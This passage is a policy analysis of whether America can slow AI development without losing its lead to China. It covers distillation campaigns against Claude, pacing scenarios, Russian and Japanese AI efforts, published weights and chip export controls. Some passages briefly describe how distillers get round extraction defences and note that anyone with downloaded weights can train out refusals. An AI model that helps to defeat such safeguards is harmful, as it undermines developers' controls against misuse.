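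Distillation can save so much because imitating a solution takes fewer resources than finding it. American developers now spend more than half of their computing resources on methods related to reinforcement learning, up from a twentieth in early 2024, according to Hindustan Times' *China increasingly depends on copying American AI*. A follower can collect the successful answers from this training and train its own model on them directly. One small DeepSeek model improved from 14.6 to 45.8 per cent on a mathematics test after training on 800,000 examples from the company's most powerful model.

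Epoch AI's *Keeping up with the GPTs* (2026) separately reaches a similar figure. It tentatively estimates that distillation lets a developer get close to frontier performance with several times less compute, though probably not ten times less. When developers trained Alibaba's Qwen2.5 models on R1's outputs, the 32-billion-parameter model scored 72.6 per cent on AIME, a mathematics competition, against 79.8 for R1 itself. The 1.5-billion-parameter model scored only 28.9. Distilled models may also do well on the tests their makers had in mind but worse on other tasks, and developers still seem to need their own large-scale reinforcement learning to produce models that can reason across many kinds of task.

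Epoch's "several times" agrees with IFP's factor of four, but both estimates rest partly on the same R1 experiments, so their agreement is weaker confirmation than it looks. Saif Khan of the Centre for Technology & Statecraft in Washington thinks the gap could almost double without distillation, according to Hindustan Times. He seems to mean fewer months, though, because the article puts the present gap at three to six. According to War on the Rocks, a security policy website, distillation would be hard to separate from the other causes of China's progress. Sokhansanj (2026), in *Responding to AI Distillation Without Panic*, wants policymakers to find out how much distillation contributes before they write new restrictions.

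ChinaTalk suspects that drafting as a whole is worth more than 6.5 months. American companies pay a premium for new datasets and reinforcement learning environments, and suppliers often sell the same products more widely a few months later for much less. The estimate is plausible, but it is hard to reconcile with the two months that ChinaTalk adds to the American lead. If compute alone should give a lead of 13 months and the true lead is nine, China has recovered only four months by all methods combined. For drafting to be worth more than 6.5 months, the lead from compute alone would have to be longer than the 13 months IFP calculates.

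### Distillation campaigns and the defences against them

The Chinese company MiniMax accounted for roughly 13 million of the 16 million exchanges in the campaigns that Anthropic disclosed in February, according to ChinaTalk. It concentrated on agentic coding, in which a model writes and tests software by itself. In September Anthropic reported later, much larger campaigns, in which five Chinese companies collected more than 180 million messages from its models in five months. Alibaba accounted for more than 151 million of them, mainly on software engineering and other long tasks.

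Epoch estimates that MiniMax may have obtained 100 billion tokens from Claude, while about 4 billion are enough to distil R1. The American think tank CNAS (2026) adds that once one Chinese developer has absorbed an American model's abilities, others can distil from that developer's model. Distillation also frees Chinese compute for other uses, because the American company's servers generate the training data.

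These figures come mostly from Anthropic, which wants Congress to outlaw industrial-scale distillation and has a commercial reason to describe its rivals as copiers. Chinese documents provide some evidence too. Reuters reviewed more than 300 of them, including papers, patents and job notices, and found that distillation had spread from academic experiments to ordinary industrial use, according to The Straits Times' *China taps US AI models to train home-grown rivals*. Much of this work produces small, cheap models for particular jobs, such as those in factories. The documents confirm that Chinese developers rely on American outputs, but they are weaker evidence of how much the best Chinese models depend on those outputs.

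Not all Chinese companies accept this dependence. Zhang Yiming, the founder of ByteDance, banned his AI division from distilling other companies' models. He said that copying Claude could at best keep narrowing the gap with American models and would make it hard to surpass them, according to a Chinese report cited in AI Under Heaven's *The Imitation Trap*. He may also have wanted to avoid trouble with the White House. The blog Interconnected argues that for other companies, distillation is a quick way to make up for missing training data.

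American companies have begun to block distillation. Anthropic and OpenAI now hide their models' full reasoning, use classifiers to detect extraction and check any reasoning that customers send back. Anthropic also charges for requests that its models refuse because they look like distillation. It says that, on early evidence, distillers now collect 90 to 99 per cent less data. OpenAI says its own testers used to recover hidden reasoning in 54 per cent of attempts and now succeed in fewer than 1 per cent. Anthropic's measures may cost it about 5 to 7 per cent of its revenue, so it presumably takes the problem seriously.

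But Anthropic expects attackers to find ways around the new measures. Grey-market sellers in China resell access to Claude through foreign intermediaries, and some also sell their customers' conversations as training data. Researchers have trained a model to reconstruct plausible reasoning from a question, its answer and a short summary, and other models improved greatly after training on these reconstructions. Coding ability is particularly hard to protect. A developer who uses Claude to edit files and run tests can see each action even if the reasoning is hidden. A Chinese company can run the tests to find out which code works, train on that code and continue with its own reinforcement learning.

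### Two ways to slow down

A ChinaTalk article examines two forms that an American slowdown could take. In one, the government restricts the inputs to AI development, for example by capping compute or limiting the use of AI to automate AI research. The article concludes that the United States would then lose a sizable part of its lead, but probably not all of it.

The loss could be smaller than people expect, based on IFP's numbers. If American companies gave up half of their development compute, their compute advantage would fall from 16 times to eight, which is worth 9.75 months instead of 13. If Chinese developers still recovered half of that lead through distillation, they would be about 4.9 months behind instead of 6.5. If American companies gave up three quarters of their compute, they would still lead by about three months. If distillation instead recovered a fixed 6.5 months, halving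 American compute would leave a lead of 3.25 months, and giving up three quarters would leave none. That seems less likely, because a follower close behind has less to copy.

In the other scenario, American companies keep building at full speed but delay releasing new models so they can test them for longer. ChinaTalk argues that this would preserve the true gap and might widen it, since Chinese companies would have fewer new models to learn from. If learning from American models puts Chinese companies about six months ahead of where they would otherwise be, and American companies delay their releases by six months, Chinese companies lose roughly six months of new material. Epoch's analysis also mentions that frontier companies could make distillation difficult by keeping their best models for themselves or for selected customers.

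The author doesn't count delayed release as pacing, because capabilities would grow as fast as before inside the companies. Delaying release would do nothing about an accident like the Hugging Face attack, in which most of the agents ran a model that OpenAI had never released. It would help with misuse by customers, and it could be combined with limits on inputs. American companies would lose revenue under either scenario, but the author doubts that all of it would go to Chinese companies.

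The author concludes from this that the United States could regulate on its own, without necessarily needing an agreement with China. This goes well beyond the position of Amodei, who accepts that Chinese developers would pull ahead if American developers slowed by more than their lead.

### An illustration

An example with invented numbers can show when the American lead would survive. Suppose American developers move at a pace of 1, meaning they make one month of progress per month at today's speed. Chinese developers move at a pace of 0.5 from their own work, plus 0.0714 for each month they are behind, because a bigger lag gives them more to copy. They therefore speed up as they fall back and slow down as they catch up. At a lag of seven months, copying adds about 0.5, so the Chinese pace is also about 1 and the lag stays the same.

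If the American pace falls to 0.7, China starts to catch up, but more slowly as it gets closer and has less to copy. The lag is about 4.6 months after a year and eventually settles at 2.8 months. These figures are months of progress at the old American pace. At the slower pace, America needs four calendar months to make 2.8 months of progress, so measuring how long ago America was at China's current level would give a gap of four months. If the American pace falls to 0.4, China draws level after about 25 months, because its own work, without copying, now advances faster than the Americans do.

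So the United States eventually loses the lead only if it slows below the speed China can reach unaided. The next table uses different values for that unaided speed. Each row assumes that drafting provides the rest of China's current speed, so the lag would stay at seven months if the United States didn't slow down.

| Chinese pace from its own work | American pace falls to 0.7 | American pace falls to 0.4 |
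|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | Lag settles at 2.8 months | China draws level after 25 months |
| 0.8 | China draws level after 38 months | China draws level after 14 months |
| 1 | China draws level after 23 months | China draws level after 12 months |

The bottom row assumes the continuation claim is fully true, so nothing the Americans do affects Chinese developers. Even then, a 30 per cent slowdown by American developers would take almost two years to use up a seven-month lead.

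If Amodei's proposed waiting period set American developers back three months a year, their pace would be 0.75. With the figures in the top row, a seven-month lead would shrink to about four months after two years and would never fall below 3.5 months.

We can't tell from IFP's estimate which row is right. IFP estimates that without distillation China would be about 13 months behind instead of 6.5. But a country that stays 13 months behind is advancing as fast as the leader, so the estimate is compatible with an own pace of 1. It measures how far distillation has moved China forward, while a forecast depends on how fast China would move without it. Chinese developers also copy methods and depend on foreign chips, which suggests that their own pace is below 1. But nobody has measured that pace, and ChinaTalk's optimistic conclusion about limits on inputs depends on it.

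In the same model, if better defences halved the benefit of drafting and China's own pace was 0.5, the lag would grow towards 14 months with the Americans at full speed. With the Americans at 0.7, it would settle at 5.6 months, not far below today's lag. American companies could therefore slow down by almost a third without losing much of their lead, provided that the defences lasted and didn't push Chinese companies into faster work of their own.

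Delaying releases could widen the American lead while public rankings showed it shrinking. Suppose American companies release nothing new for six months but keep working at full pace, and China can copy only released models. If China's own pace is 0.5, it moves from seven months to about two months behind the best public model, but falls from seven to about eight months behind the best model inside an American company. A government that judged the race by public rankings might well abandon the policy while it was working.

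### What could make China faster

The best-known reason to expect fast Chinese progress is efficiency. DeepSeek and others have found ways to get more from few chips, and scarcity gives them a strong motive to keep looking. According to Epoch's analysis, however, companies with little compute are more likely to innovate slower than faster. Testing a new method takes a lot of compute, and most of the compute that AI companies buy goes into experiments. Some innovations also help more in larger training runs. OpenAI and Google, which have plenty of compute, produced modern language models, the laws that predict how these models improve with scale, and reasoning models.

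Efficient methods also spread in both directions. An American company can read a Chinese paper or examine a published model, then use the same method on ten times as many chips, so the gap in compute remains. Epoch's author admits to having limited evidence and doesn't rule out a breakthrough that would change this conclusion. The argument is also incomplete when applied to pacing, because it assumes that American companies can use all their compute for whatever research they like. If a law limited their experiments, they would lose some of their advantage.

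China's supply of talent is part of the same objection. More than half of the world's top AI researchers are of Chinese origin, measured by papers at NeurIPS, the field's main conference. But many of them work in the United States. Qian's *Why the US May Never Feel Comfortable Pacing* cites research that followed 100 Chinese-origin researchers who worked at American institutions in 2019 and found 87 still there in 2025. At the end of 2025, DeepSeek had a twentieth as many staff as Anthropic. Chinese companies struggle to recruit from the United States because they offer lower pay and fewer chips for experiments.

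Domestic chips would matter more than either, because they could end the shortage. The United States makes about 50 times as much AI computing power as China, according to 80,000 Hours. Chinese factories can't buy the best lithography machines or make enough of the fast memory that AI chips need. Huawei, the leading Chinese chip designer, could use Chinese-made memory in only about 16 per cent of this year's AI chips. When DeepSeek released its V4 model at a low price, CFR said the price hardly mattered while the company lacked the compute to serve many customers.

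The AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, expected China to make significant numbers of its own advanced chips in the early 2030s if export controls stayed leaky, and in the late 2030s if the United States enforced them strictly and extended them to equipment and components. Epoch's author thinks the capability gap is unlikely to narrow much in the next two or three years but is less sure about later years. A pause of a year or two would probably end before Chinese chips could decide which country leads, though a decade-long slowdown might not.

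China generates about twice as much electricity as the United States, but Qian argues that industry uses almost two thirds of it and that power is useless for AI without chips. Cheap electricity does make inefficient chips cheaper to run, and it would become a serious advantage if China obtained enough of them. The AI Futures Project accepts that China will be in a strong position if the decisive advances don't come until the 2030s.

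China could also pool the chips it already has. The AI Futures Project estimated that in 2024 the United States had about 75 per cent of the world's advanced AI chips and China 15 per cent, and expected the shares to stay about the same through 2027. That five-to-one ratio is much lower than IFP's 16 to one because it compares countries rather than their top AI companies. In the group's scenario, China starts pooling its chips in 2026 until a single national project has 10 per cent of the world's total. The leading American company has 15 to 20 per cent, so its advantage is at most twofold. On IFP's figures, that is worth only two to three months.

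The sixteenfold gap between companies suggests that China hadn't pooled its chips on that scale by late 2026. It might do so if an American slowdown brought the lead within reach. This seems the hardest objection to answer, because pooling requires only a political decision, not new factories or a scientific breakthrough. Kyle Chan said in written testimony to a congressional committee that Chinese policymakers mainly want AI to improve industry and services and aren't trying to build artificial general intelligence, a system that matches people at most mental work. Such priorities can change, and according to the Epoch article, the latest Five-Year Plan shows signs that they already are.

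American restraint could also make Chinese developers less ambitious, since they have often taken their direction from American products. AI Under Heaven cites a source who said DeepSeek would probably be working on self-driving cars if OpenAI hadn't launched ChatGPT. The company had been considering nuclear fusion and air taxis. Chinese developers usually release their equivalents of new American models four to six months later. With fewer American models to follow, their investors and managers would have less idea of what was worth attempting. This effect would be weakest on companies that already want to overtake American developers.

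AI that speeds up AI research could help either side. It should normally favour the American frontier companies, which can run more copies of better models, and Epoch's author expects it to widen the gap in the next few years even if the gap in compute stays the same. But some proposals for pacing would restrict this research. If Chinese companies automated their research while American companies waited, Chinese progress would speed up as American progress slowed. IFP expects Chinese organisations to have a model as capable as Claude Mythos by the end of 2026. Automated research depends most on coding, which is also the skill Chinese companies have copied most and where they are least far behind.

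A shortage of chips would limit what Chinese developers could do with such a model. The AI Futures Project modelled a developer whose AI systems are equivalent to a thousand times as many researchers, each as good as the best human ones. It found that progress becomes only 25 times as fast, because the researchers have to wait for compute to test their ideas. This is a strong reason not to worry about a few thousand extra Chinese engineers, but a much weaker reason not to worry about automation, since a developer going even twice as fast as today would soon overtake one that had slowed to 0.7 times today's speed.

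IFP's version of pacing is meant to avoid this danger. It would apply only once automated research passed a threshold of serious risk, and would then move people and compute into safety work or into spreading existing AI more widely. IFP thinks capabilities might still improve much faster than they do today. In that case, the American pace in the illustration would stay above 1, and the United States would keep its lead over China if China continued at its present speed, but could lose it if China had automated its own research without limits.

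## What Russia, Japan and other countries could build without the United States

China is the only country besides the United States with developers near the frontier, but critics of American restraint often name Russia and Japan alongside China. Whether the comparison is fair depends on what those two countries are expected to do. A country may push the frontier by training models more capable than any that exist. It may follow at a distance, training its own models to match what the leaders' models did a year or more earlier. Or it may only adapt models that others have published, for uses such as a bank's call centre or military intelligence.

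Developing frontier models takes billions of dollars and enormous numbers of advanced chips, but a few engineers with a few machines can sometimes adapt a published model. So a country with no hope of leading in AI may still be able to do some of the things that campaigners want to prevent.

### Russia's models and their foreign parts

Sber, a state-controlled savings bank that rebuilt itself as a technology group, makes the GigaChat models. In November 2026 it released GigaChat 4 and published the weights under a licence that lets anyone change the model and build it into commercial products. According to ITWeb's *GigaChat 4, Kandinsky 6.5 and other AI initiatives*, the model scored 87 points on general tasks, the same as DeepSeek V4.1 Flash, and 86 in Russian conversation, where Alibaba's Qwen 3.5 scored 82. These are Sber's own results, and the comparison covers four Chinese models and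 Mistral's Large 4 but no American one. Sber also acknowledged, in an announcement NewsX published as *Sber unveils next generation of GigaChat 4, models capable of operating autonomously*, that leading foreign models could already do the long, many-step tasks it was advertising.

In July, Sber (2026) described its previous model, GigaChat 3.5 Ultra, as close to DeepSeek 3.2 on several measures. DeepSeek 3.2 had scored below OpenAI's o3, released in April 2025, on Epoch's index. If those measures are representative, a rough estimate is that Russia's best model in July was at least 14 months behind the American frontier, about twice China's average lag.

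Russian models do worse in independent rankings. In late 2025 the best one came 25th on the Russian-language version of LM Arena, a site where users rate AI models, behind older versions of ChatGPT and Gemini, according to Hindustan Times' *Putin Wanted AI Supremacy*. GigaChat 4 is newer than that ranking and should do better, though Chinese and American models have also improved since.

How Russian these models are depends on what the developer borrowed. It can copy a foreign architecture, the plan for how a model's parameters connect, and train the parameters from scratch, which saves research but not much computing. Or it can take another company's trained parameters, known as weights, and train them further on Russian text, which saves most of the computing too. *Russia's AI Law Puts Control Ahead of Capability* (Kuteynikov and Popovets, 2026) reports that Sber trains GigaChat from scratch,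 but on an architecture that its engineers describe as modelled on DeepSeek's. Yandex, the Russian search company, used the weights of a Qwen model to build YandexGPT 5 Pro. T-Bank and the telecoms group MTS built their models on successive generations of Qwen.

T-Bank says that adapting an existing model costs up to 90 per cent less than training one from scratch, according to The Russia Program's *Russia Is Drifting from U.S. to Chinese Technological Dependency*. The Russia Program itself says that Russian companies lack the chips to train their own models and can only adapt existing ones.

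That now looks too pessimistic. CNews' *«Яндекс» выпустил мощный суверенный ИИ, хорошо справляющийся с вопросами на русском языке* (2026) reports that in September 2026 Yandex published an experimental model, which the company says it trained from scratch without foreign components. Yandex says the model tied with a small Qwen model at olympiad mathematics and beat a larger DeepSeek model on factual questions. It has 80 billion parameters and uses only 3 billion of them on any one request, so it is far smaller than Kimi K3. Yandex and Sber can therefore probably train respectable models by themselves, which is enough to follow the frontier but far from enough to lead it.

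### Russian chips and money

Russia can't make modern processors. Its companies designed two families, Elbrus and Baikal, but the Taiwanese manufacturer TSMC produced both and suspended shipments after Russia invaded Ukraine in 2022. The Russia Program reports that more than 300,000 Baikal processors, some half-finished, were stranded in Taiwan. Chinese factories refused to take over the work because they feared American sanctions. AI chips are harder to make than these ordinary processors.

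Foreign AI chips still reach Russia, but in smaller numbers. Russian imports of graphics processors and other AI chips were 84 per cent lower in 2024 than before the war, according to Wall Street Journal figures cited in the Atlantic Council's *Russia wants to sell ‘sovereign AI’ abroad. Here’s what it’s really selling*. The figures leave out some shipments through third countries, so the true fall is probably smaller. Бикбов (2026), a Russian commentator who welcomes the country's new AI law, acknowledges in *Искусственный, суверенный, свой* that the big Russian models run on American chips brought in by parallel import, without the manufacturer's consent. Sber said in May 2026 that it was looking for Chinese chips instead. It would have to compete for them with Chinese developers, who don't have enough either.

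Money is scarce too. Russian AI companies raised about $30 million in venture funding in 2024, Hindustan Times reported, while OpenAI alone raised more than $6 billion. The comparison exaggerates the difference for state-backed groups like Sber, which don't depend on venture funds, but it is a fairly good guide to the prospects of a new Russian company. The Carnegie Endowment (2026) points out that the most successful Russian technology businesses now operate abroad. Its example is Nebius, which the founder of Yandex set up in the Netherlands and which has a contract worth billions of dollars to supply Microsoft with AI computing power.

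### What the Russian state wants, and what it requires

Vladimir Putin told an AI conference in November 2025 that Russia "cannot allow critical dependence on foreign systems." An American slowdown wouldn't remove that motive, and might strengthen it if Russian officials saw a chance to catch up. They also hope to sell AI abroad. Sber is trying to win over governments in Africa, Asia and Latin America that want their own AI but can't afford to build it. One of its executives told Reuters, though, that the first systems might be slower and less advanced than the best foreign ones.

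War gives the Russian state another reason to continue developing AI. Russian planning documents consistently treat drones and AI as two overarching priorities, according to CSIS's *How Russia Is Building a Sovereign Drone Ecosystem for AI-Driven Autonomy*, and Russia is gradually moving towards machines that make their own decisions on the battlefield. Ukrainian military intelligence reported in 2025 that one Russian attack drone, the V2U, could find and choose targets using a small Nvidia computer on a Chinese-made board. The claim comes from one side in the war, but the capability is technically unremarkable. Software that recognises a vehicle and steers towards it can run on a cheap module and depends little on the large language models that pacing would slow down.

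Russia's first AI law took effect on 1 September 2026. It covers general-purpose models with at least a billion parameters, including some small enough to run on a laptop. Developers can apply for two privileged labels. A "sovereign" model must be under a Russian developer's control at every stage, while a "national" one may contain foreign components with open licences. Both must generate and store their answers in Russian-owned data centres in Russia. The government can reserve some uses for models with these labels, as RTVI's *Суверенный и национальный* explains. The law therefore lets companies adapt openly licensed Chinese weights and still receive state support.

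Both kinds of model must also conform to "traditional Russian spiritual and moral values". Under a draft scheme that Kuteynikov and Popovets describe, accredited laboratories would test a model with questions and try to get past its safeguards, and a ministry would then decide whether it passed. Laboratories with those skills could also check whether a model helps people make biological weapons. But the law exists mainly to support and control developers, and testing a model's answers about family and country would not slow down a dangerous one.

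### Japan

Japan's problems are almost the opposite of Russia's. It has money, engineers and legal access to American chips, but so far it has no model near the frontier, and none that Artificial Analysis ranks as high as Mistral's Large 4.

The best-known Japanese AI companies have mostly not tried to compete on size. Sakana AI, founded in Tokyo in 2023, is known for merging existing open models into better ones and building research agents on top of foreign models. Preferred Networks has trained a family of Japanese-language models, PLaMo, from scratch and designs its own AI chips. SoftBank, the technology investor, is the most ambitious, but it is closely tied to an American developer because it has been investing in OpenAI, according to Xinhua's *SoftBank's CEO outlines 4 pillars to drive AI expansion*.

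The Japanese government wants a domestic alternative. On 30 June 2026 the economy ministry chose Noetra, a SoftBank-led group, to receive most of its support, according to News On Japan's *METI to Provide 1 Trillion Yen to SoftBank Alliance and Others*. Chen (2026), in *Japan launches US$6.2 billion AI initiative*, puts the public money at up to 1 trillion yen over five years, with 387.3 billion in the first year and the rest depending on progress. This is one of Japan's largest AI investments, but Scott Alexander expected training GPT-6 alone to cost at least $25 billion, four times Japan's five-year budget.

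Japan doesn't appear to be trying to overtake OpenAI. SoftBank's partners, which include Honda, Sony, NEC and two steelmakers, want a model of about 1 trillion parameters by the end of the decade, according to The Decoder's *Steel giants, automakers, and banks plan to build Japan's answer*. Kimi K3 was already nearly three times that size in July 2026. Parameter counts are a crude measure, though, and a model that controls factory machines may not need to be the largest. The government hopes to have 10 million AI-equipped robots at work by 2040, according to CNA's *Japan plans sovereign AI model, 10 million AI robots* (2026).

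Concern about data explains much of the effort. Large Japanese companies increasingly rely on models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Alibaba, and they worry about sending details of their factories to foreign servers. SoftBank therefore plans to keep all processing in Japan, partly in a former Sharp display factory near Osaka. According to Exame's *Uma IA com 1 trilhão de parâmetros* (2026), SoftBank will fill the building with graphics processors, and Preferred Networks will help build the model. American companies design nearly all the advanced processors Japan could buy for this, so the project would reduce Japan's dependence on American models but leave its dependence on American chips about the same.

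Japanese law wouldn't stop any of these companies. The AI Promotion Act, which parliament passed in May 2025, is mainly meant to encourage AI. It created a headquarters under the prime minister, required a national plan and asked companies to cooperate with government policy. It doesn't require developers to test models for dangerous abilities or to stop if they find any. Officials can investigate cases in which AI violates people's rights and offer guidance, but the act contains no penalties, and a developer that refused to follow the guidance wouldn't be breaking it. Japanese companies often follow official guidance voluntarily, so the law may achieve more than its text suggests.

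Russia and Japan would both probably continue developing AI if American developers slowed down. Russia has a strong military motive but too few chips. Japan would have plenty of chips for as long as the United States kept selling them, and its plan centres on robots. Neither country has several developers within about eight months of the frontier, as China does.

### France, South Korea and the Emirates

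France comes closest to the leaders. Mistral's Large 4, released in October 2026, trails the best Chinese open models overall, but it scored 82 per cent on the end-to-end cybersecurity test. A developer behind the leaders can therefore still build a model that is very good at one dangerous skill. Mistral must, however, obey the European Union's AI Act, which puts extra duties on developers of models trained with very large amounts of compute and allows fines for breaches.

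South Korea is due to get more AI hardware than most countries. In October 2025 Nvidia agreed to supply more than 260,000 advanced chips to the government and the country's largest companies. The government also runs a contest to produce a domestic model. In January 2026 it eliminated Naver, the country's leading internet company, because part of Naver's entry used weights from Alibaba's Qwen. Naver's choice shows that published weights attract even companies that could do without them. South Korea's AI law took effect the same month. Unlike Japan's, it imposes fines, but the maximum is 30 million won, or about $20,000.

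The United Arab Emirates has used its energy and money to gain a place in AI development. In May 2025 it announced a data-centre campus in Abu Dhabi with a planned capacity of 5 gigawatts, almost twice The Russia Program's figure for all Russian data centres in April 2024. OpenAI is one of the partners. An Abu Dhabi university built K2 Think, a reasoning model that attracted attention in 2025, on Qwen weights. The campus could one day hold enough compute to train a frontier model, but anyone training one there would need American licences for the chips and probably an American company's researchers.

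### What published weights make possible

Running a published model takes far less hardware than training one. Kimi K3's 2.8 trillion parameters take up about 1.4 terabytes if each is stored in four bits, a common form of compression. An Nvidia H200 chip has 141 gigabytes of memory, so ten could just hold the model, and sixteen, or two standard servers, would leave enough memory to run it. Serving thousands of customers would take many copies of the model, but two servers may be enough for a ministry or a criminal group. Export controls that keep a country from obtaining 100,000 chips are unlikely to keep it from obtaining sixteen. Smaller models need even less hardware. Sber says the compact version of GigaChat 4 runs on one or two graphics cards.

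Russian businesses have taken up this option quickly. Customers of MTS's cloud service used 39.1 billion tokens from Chinese models in 2025 and more than 400 billion in the first half of 2026, according to CNews' *Потребление китайских LLM в России выросло более чем в 11 раз* (2026). MTS runs the models on its own servers in Russia. Customers of Yandex's cloud used 597 billion tokens in the same half-year, according to Kommersant's *Восточный ветер в облаках* (2026). Yandex's own models supplied 54 per cent of these, Qwen and DeepSeek another third, and OpenAI's GPT-OSS 7.5 per cent, or about 45 billion tokens. OpenAI doesn't offer its services in Russia, but it published the weights of GPT-OSS in 2025 and can't control who runs them.

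The developer of a closed model keeps some control over who uses it, which it would lose by publishing the weights. Russians can still get access to Claude and GPT despite the restrictions. CNews' *Российский бизнес тратит 100-150 миллионов в месяц на «серый» доступ* (2026) reports that companies spend about 700 million roubles (about $9 million) a month on access through legal intermediaries with foreign subsidiaries. Another 100 to 150 million roubles a month goes to grey-market sellers, who often work through Chinese proxies. Grey-market service may fail for long periods, a request may pass through three or four unknown parties, and a model sold as Claude may turn out to be Kimi. American companies can make these problems worse by improving their checks, but they can't restrict a model that someone in Moscow has already downloaded.

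This also explains why a government can't easily take the ability back. It can forbid the next release and order websites in its territory to delete the last one, but people in many countries will already have copies as good as the original. Anyone with a copy can train the refusals out of the model, connect it to their own tools and run it on a military network with no link to the outside world. If every frontier developer stopped publishing models, a follower would keep the ones it had. But it would gradually fall behind developers still making progress in private, because further training usually improves a model at a particular job without giving it the general ability of a newer one.

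The Russia Program regards this permanence as an opportunity. It wants American companies to publish more models for civilian use. Russian developers fear that foreign suppliers will suddenly cut them off, as Microsoft and Oracle did in 2022, and would trust a model that nobody can switch off. The proposal might win back some influence from China. However, published models can't be withdrawn from Russian hackers either, so the case for publishing is much stronger for models with no serious ability in cyberattacks or biology. Meanwhile, Xi Jinping has proposed an open-source AI community for the BRICS group of emerging economies, which includes Russia, India and the Emirates, according to The Daily Jagran (2026).

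### Which kinds of restraint these countries could defeat

American product safety rules work without any help from these countries. These countries also aren't much of an obstacle to pacing, at least for a few years. Suppose, unrealistically, that American and Chinese developers both stopped for two years, and that Russia, 14 months behind, kept working at half the leaders' previous pace. It would make 12 months of progress and still be two months behind. At full pace it would catch up after 14 months, but it doesn't have enough chips for that. Japan, France, South Korea and the Emirates could advance faster by buying chips, but the US government can block those sales. All of these countries would matter more in a slowdown that lasted a decade, and an agreement meant to last that long would have to include them. In a shorter slowdown, they would continue developing AI, but this would make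 little difference because they are so far behind.

These countries can do more damage through misuse, because a company in any of them could host a published model without safeguards and sell access to people whom OpenAI or Anthropic would turn away. How long American restraint can delay that depends on which other developers publish their models' weights. If American and Chinese developers both kept the weights of their most dangerous models private, the best published models would come from places like France and Russia, and attackers would have to wait for developers there to catch up. By Sber's figures, that could give defenders a year or more to repair their software. If Chinese companies keep publishing models six to eight months behind the frontier, Russia's own laboratories will hardly affect the length of the delay.

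Critics have the most reason to name Russia when the concern is military use. Its army is at war and already uses AI, the state has made drones a priority, and the chips it needs for them are small enough to smuggle in boxes. An American promise to keep AI out of weapons wouldn't change any of this. Nor would a pause in training frontier models, because a drone doesn't need a frontier model to recognise a lorry.

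## How far American law and chip controls reach abroad

Training a frontier model takes tens of thousands of chips far more powerful than the few in a drone, and nearly all of them depend on American technology. That dependence gives the US government its strongest leverage over developers in other countries.

### Why American law applies in a Taiwanese factory

The Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security has restricted sales of advanced AI chips to China since October 2022. It rates each chip by its total processing performance (TPP), which is how many trillion operations the chip performs per second multiplied by the bit length of the numbers it works on. Nvidia's H100 performs about 1,979 trillion operations per second on 8-bit numbers, so its TPP is about 15,800, well above the 4,800 at which the strictest controls start.

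A seller must apply to the bureau for a licence to ship such a chip to a restricted buyer. Officials can grant the licence, attach conditions, refuse it or return the application undecided. ByteDance and Alibaba applied to put 1.12 million of Nvidia's H200 chips in their own data centres in Southeast Asia, and the bureau returned every application undecided, according to ChinaTalk's *Remote Access Buys Six Months of AI Lead*. Before November 2026, shipments to about 40 countries needed a licence. So did shipments anywhere to a company with its headquarters or ultimate parent in China, Macau or a country under an American arms embargo, as The Legal 500's *‘AI Diffusion’ 2.0* (2026) explains.

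The controls also cover chips that never enter the United States. Nvidia designs its chips in California, but TSMC makes them in Taiwan. Under the foreign direct product rule, the United States claims authority over certain foreign-made goods if American technology or software was used directly to make them, or if the factory's essential equipment was made using such technology. Advanced chip factories all use some American machines, so the rule covers nearly every advanced chip. The bureau's *Foreign-Produced Direct Product Rule Additions, and Refinements to Controls for Advanced Computing* (December 2024) extended the rule to more foreign-made chipmaking equipment.

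TSMC obeys American chip controls because it would otherwise risk losing its American machines, software and customers. American officials have no police powers in Taiwan, and they have much less influence over a company that no longer expects anything from the United States. In May 2025 the Commerce Department warned companies worldwide that using Huawei's Ascend AI chips could break American law, because Huawei had probably relied on American technology to get them made, but Chinese companies kept using them.

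### The rule on overseas data centres

Until November 2026, a Chinese company could get around the controls by renting chips. A Malaysian company would buy and keep the chips, and the Chinese customer would use them over the internet. Michael Lawler, a Republican congressman, called this "a real tool to sidestep" the controls, and the House of Representatives passed his bill to stop it (Tang, 2026, *Trump administration moves to block China from indirect access to American AI*). ChinaTalk estimates that such rentals supply about a fifth of China's AI compute, or a third if it counts only compute that can train the most advanced models. The Institute for Progress put the share of China's AI compute at 24 per cent, as cited in Mint's *A game-changing move just gave America the edge over China in AI*.

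The bureau released a rule against this on 16 November, the day Trump left for Asia to meet Xi, and it took effect three days later. According to the bureau's announcement, *BIS Issues Rule Addressing Remote Access to American Super Intelligence Technology* (2026), the rule is meant to stop companies from using data centres in third countries to get around the existing restrictions. A supplier now needs a licence to send controlled chips to a data centre if it knows the centre will provide more than 12 million TPP (about 760 H100s) to a company based in China, Macau or an arms-embargoed country such as Russia. Sixteen H200s, which calculate about as fast as H100s, are enough to run Kimi K3, so a Chinese company can still rent the chips abroad to run it for a small number of users. The rule is a much bigger obstacle to training a new model or serving millions of customers.

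Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026) explains that the limit applies to linked data centres taken together, so a customer can't avoid it by renting a little from each. The rule also covers chips already abroad. According to National Law Review's *BIS Targets Remote Access to Advanced Computing* (2026), a data centre that bought its chips for another purpose now needs permission before renting them to a Chinese company on that scale. Companies already doing so have 90 days, until mid-February 2027, to obtain a licence or drop the customer. Mint reports that they otherwise risk fines, criminal charges or a place on a trade blacklist.

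Sellers also need a licence to send advanced chips to Singapore, Thailand, Malaysia, Indonesia or Brazil, where the bureau sees a higher risk of diversion to China, according to Reuters' *US to curb China's access to AI chips* (2026). Buyers with American headquarters are exempt if the exporter reports the shipments every month. An American cloud company can therefore equip a data centre in Malaysia without a licence, while a Malaysian competitor needs one. The bureau may also punish governments that tolerate evasion, for example by restricting imports from their countries, according to The Legal 500's *Commerce Targets Remote Access To Advanced Chips* (2026).

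The rule has gaps. It exempts chips used exclusively to recommend products or posts to users of online shops and social media. The company that runs the two largest data centres in Johor, the Malaysian state where most of this renting takes place, gets 69 per cent of its revenue from one customer. ChinaTalk believes that customer is ByteDance, the owner of TikTok. Chips that recommend videos can also train language models, so somebody will have to check what ByteDance does with them. The rule also doesn't yet cover data centres inside the United States, although ChinaTalk expects the bureau to clarify this.

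The rule changed the plans of one developer, Moonshot, before officials had punished anyone. Moonshot had been looking for Nvidia chips at European cloud companies, Hess (2026) reported in early November in *Moonshot AI reportedly seeking access to Nvidia GPUs through European neoclouds*. In the week of the rule, it dropped a $150 million deal to use Nvidia chips in Indonesia, according to The Information's *China’s Moonshot AI Scraps $150 Million Deal to Access Nvidia Chips*. Whether the effect lasts depends on enforcement, which ChinaTalk doubts will be strict. It points out that Trump pressed Nvidia's board to reinstate Jensen Huang, who had resigned as chief executive over his ties to a former executive of a company suspected of diverting chips to China.

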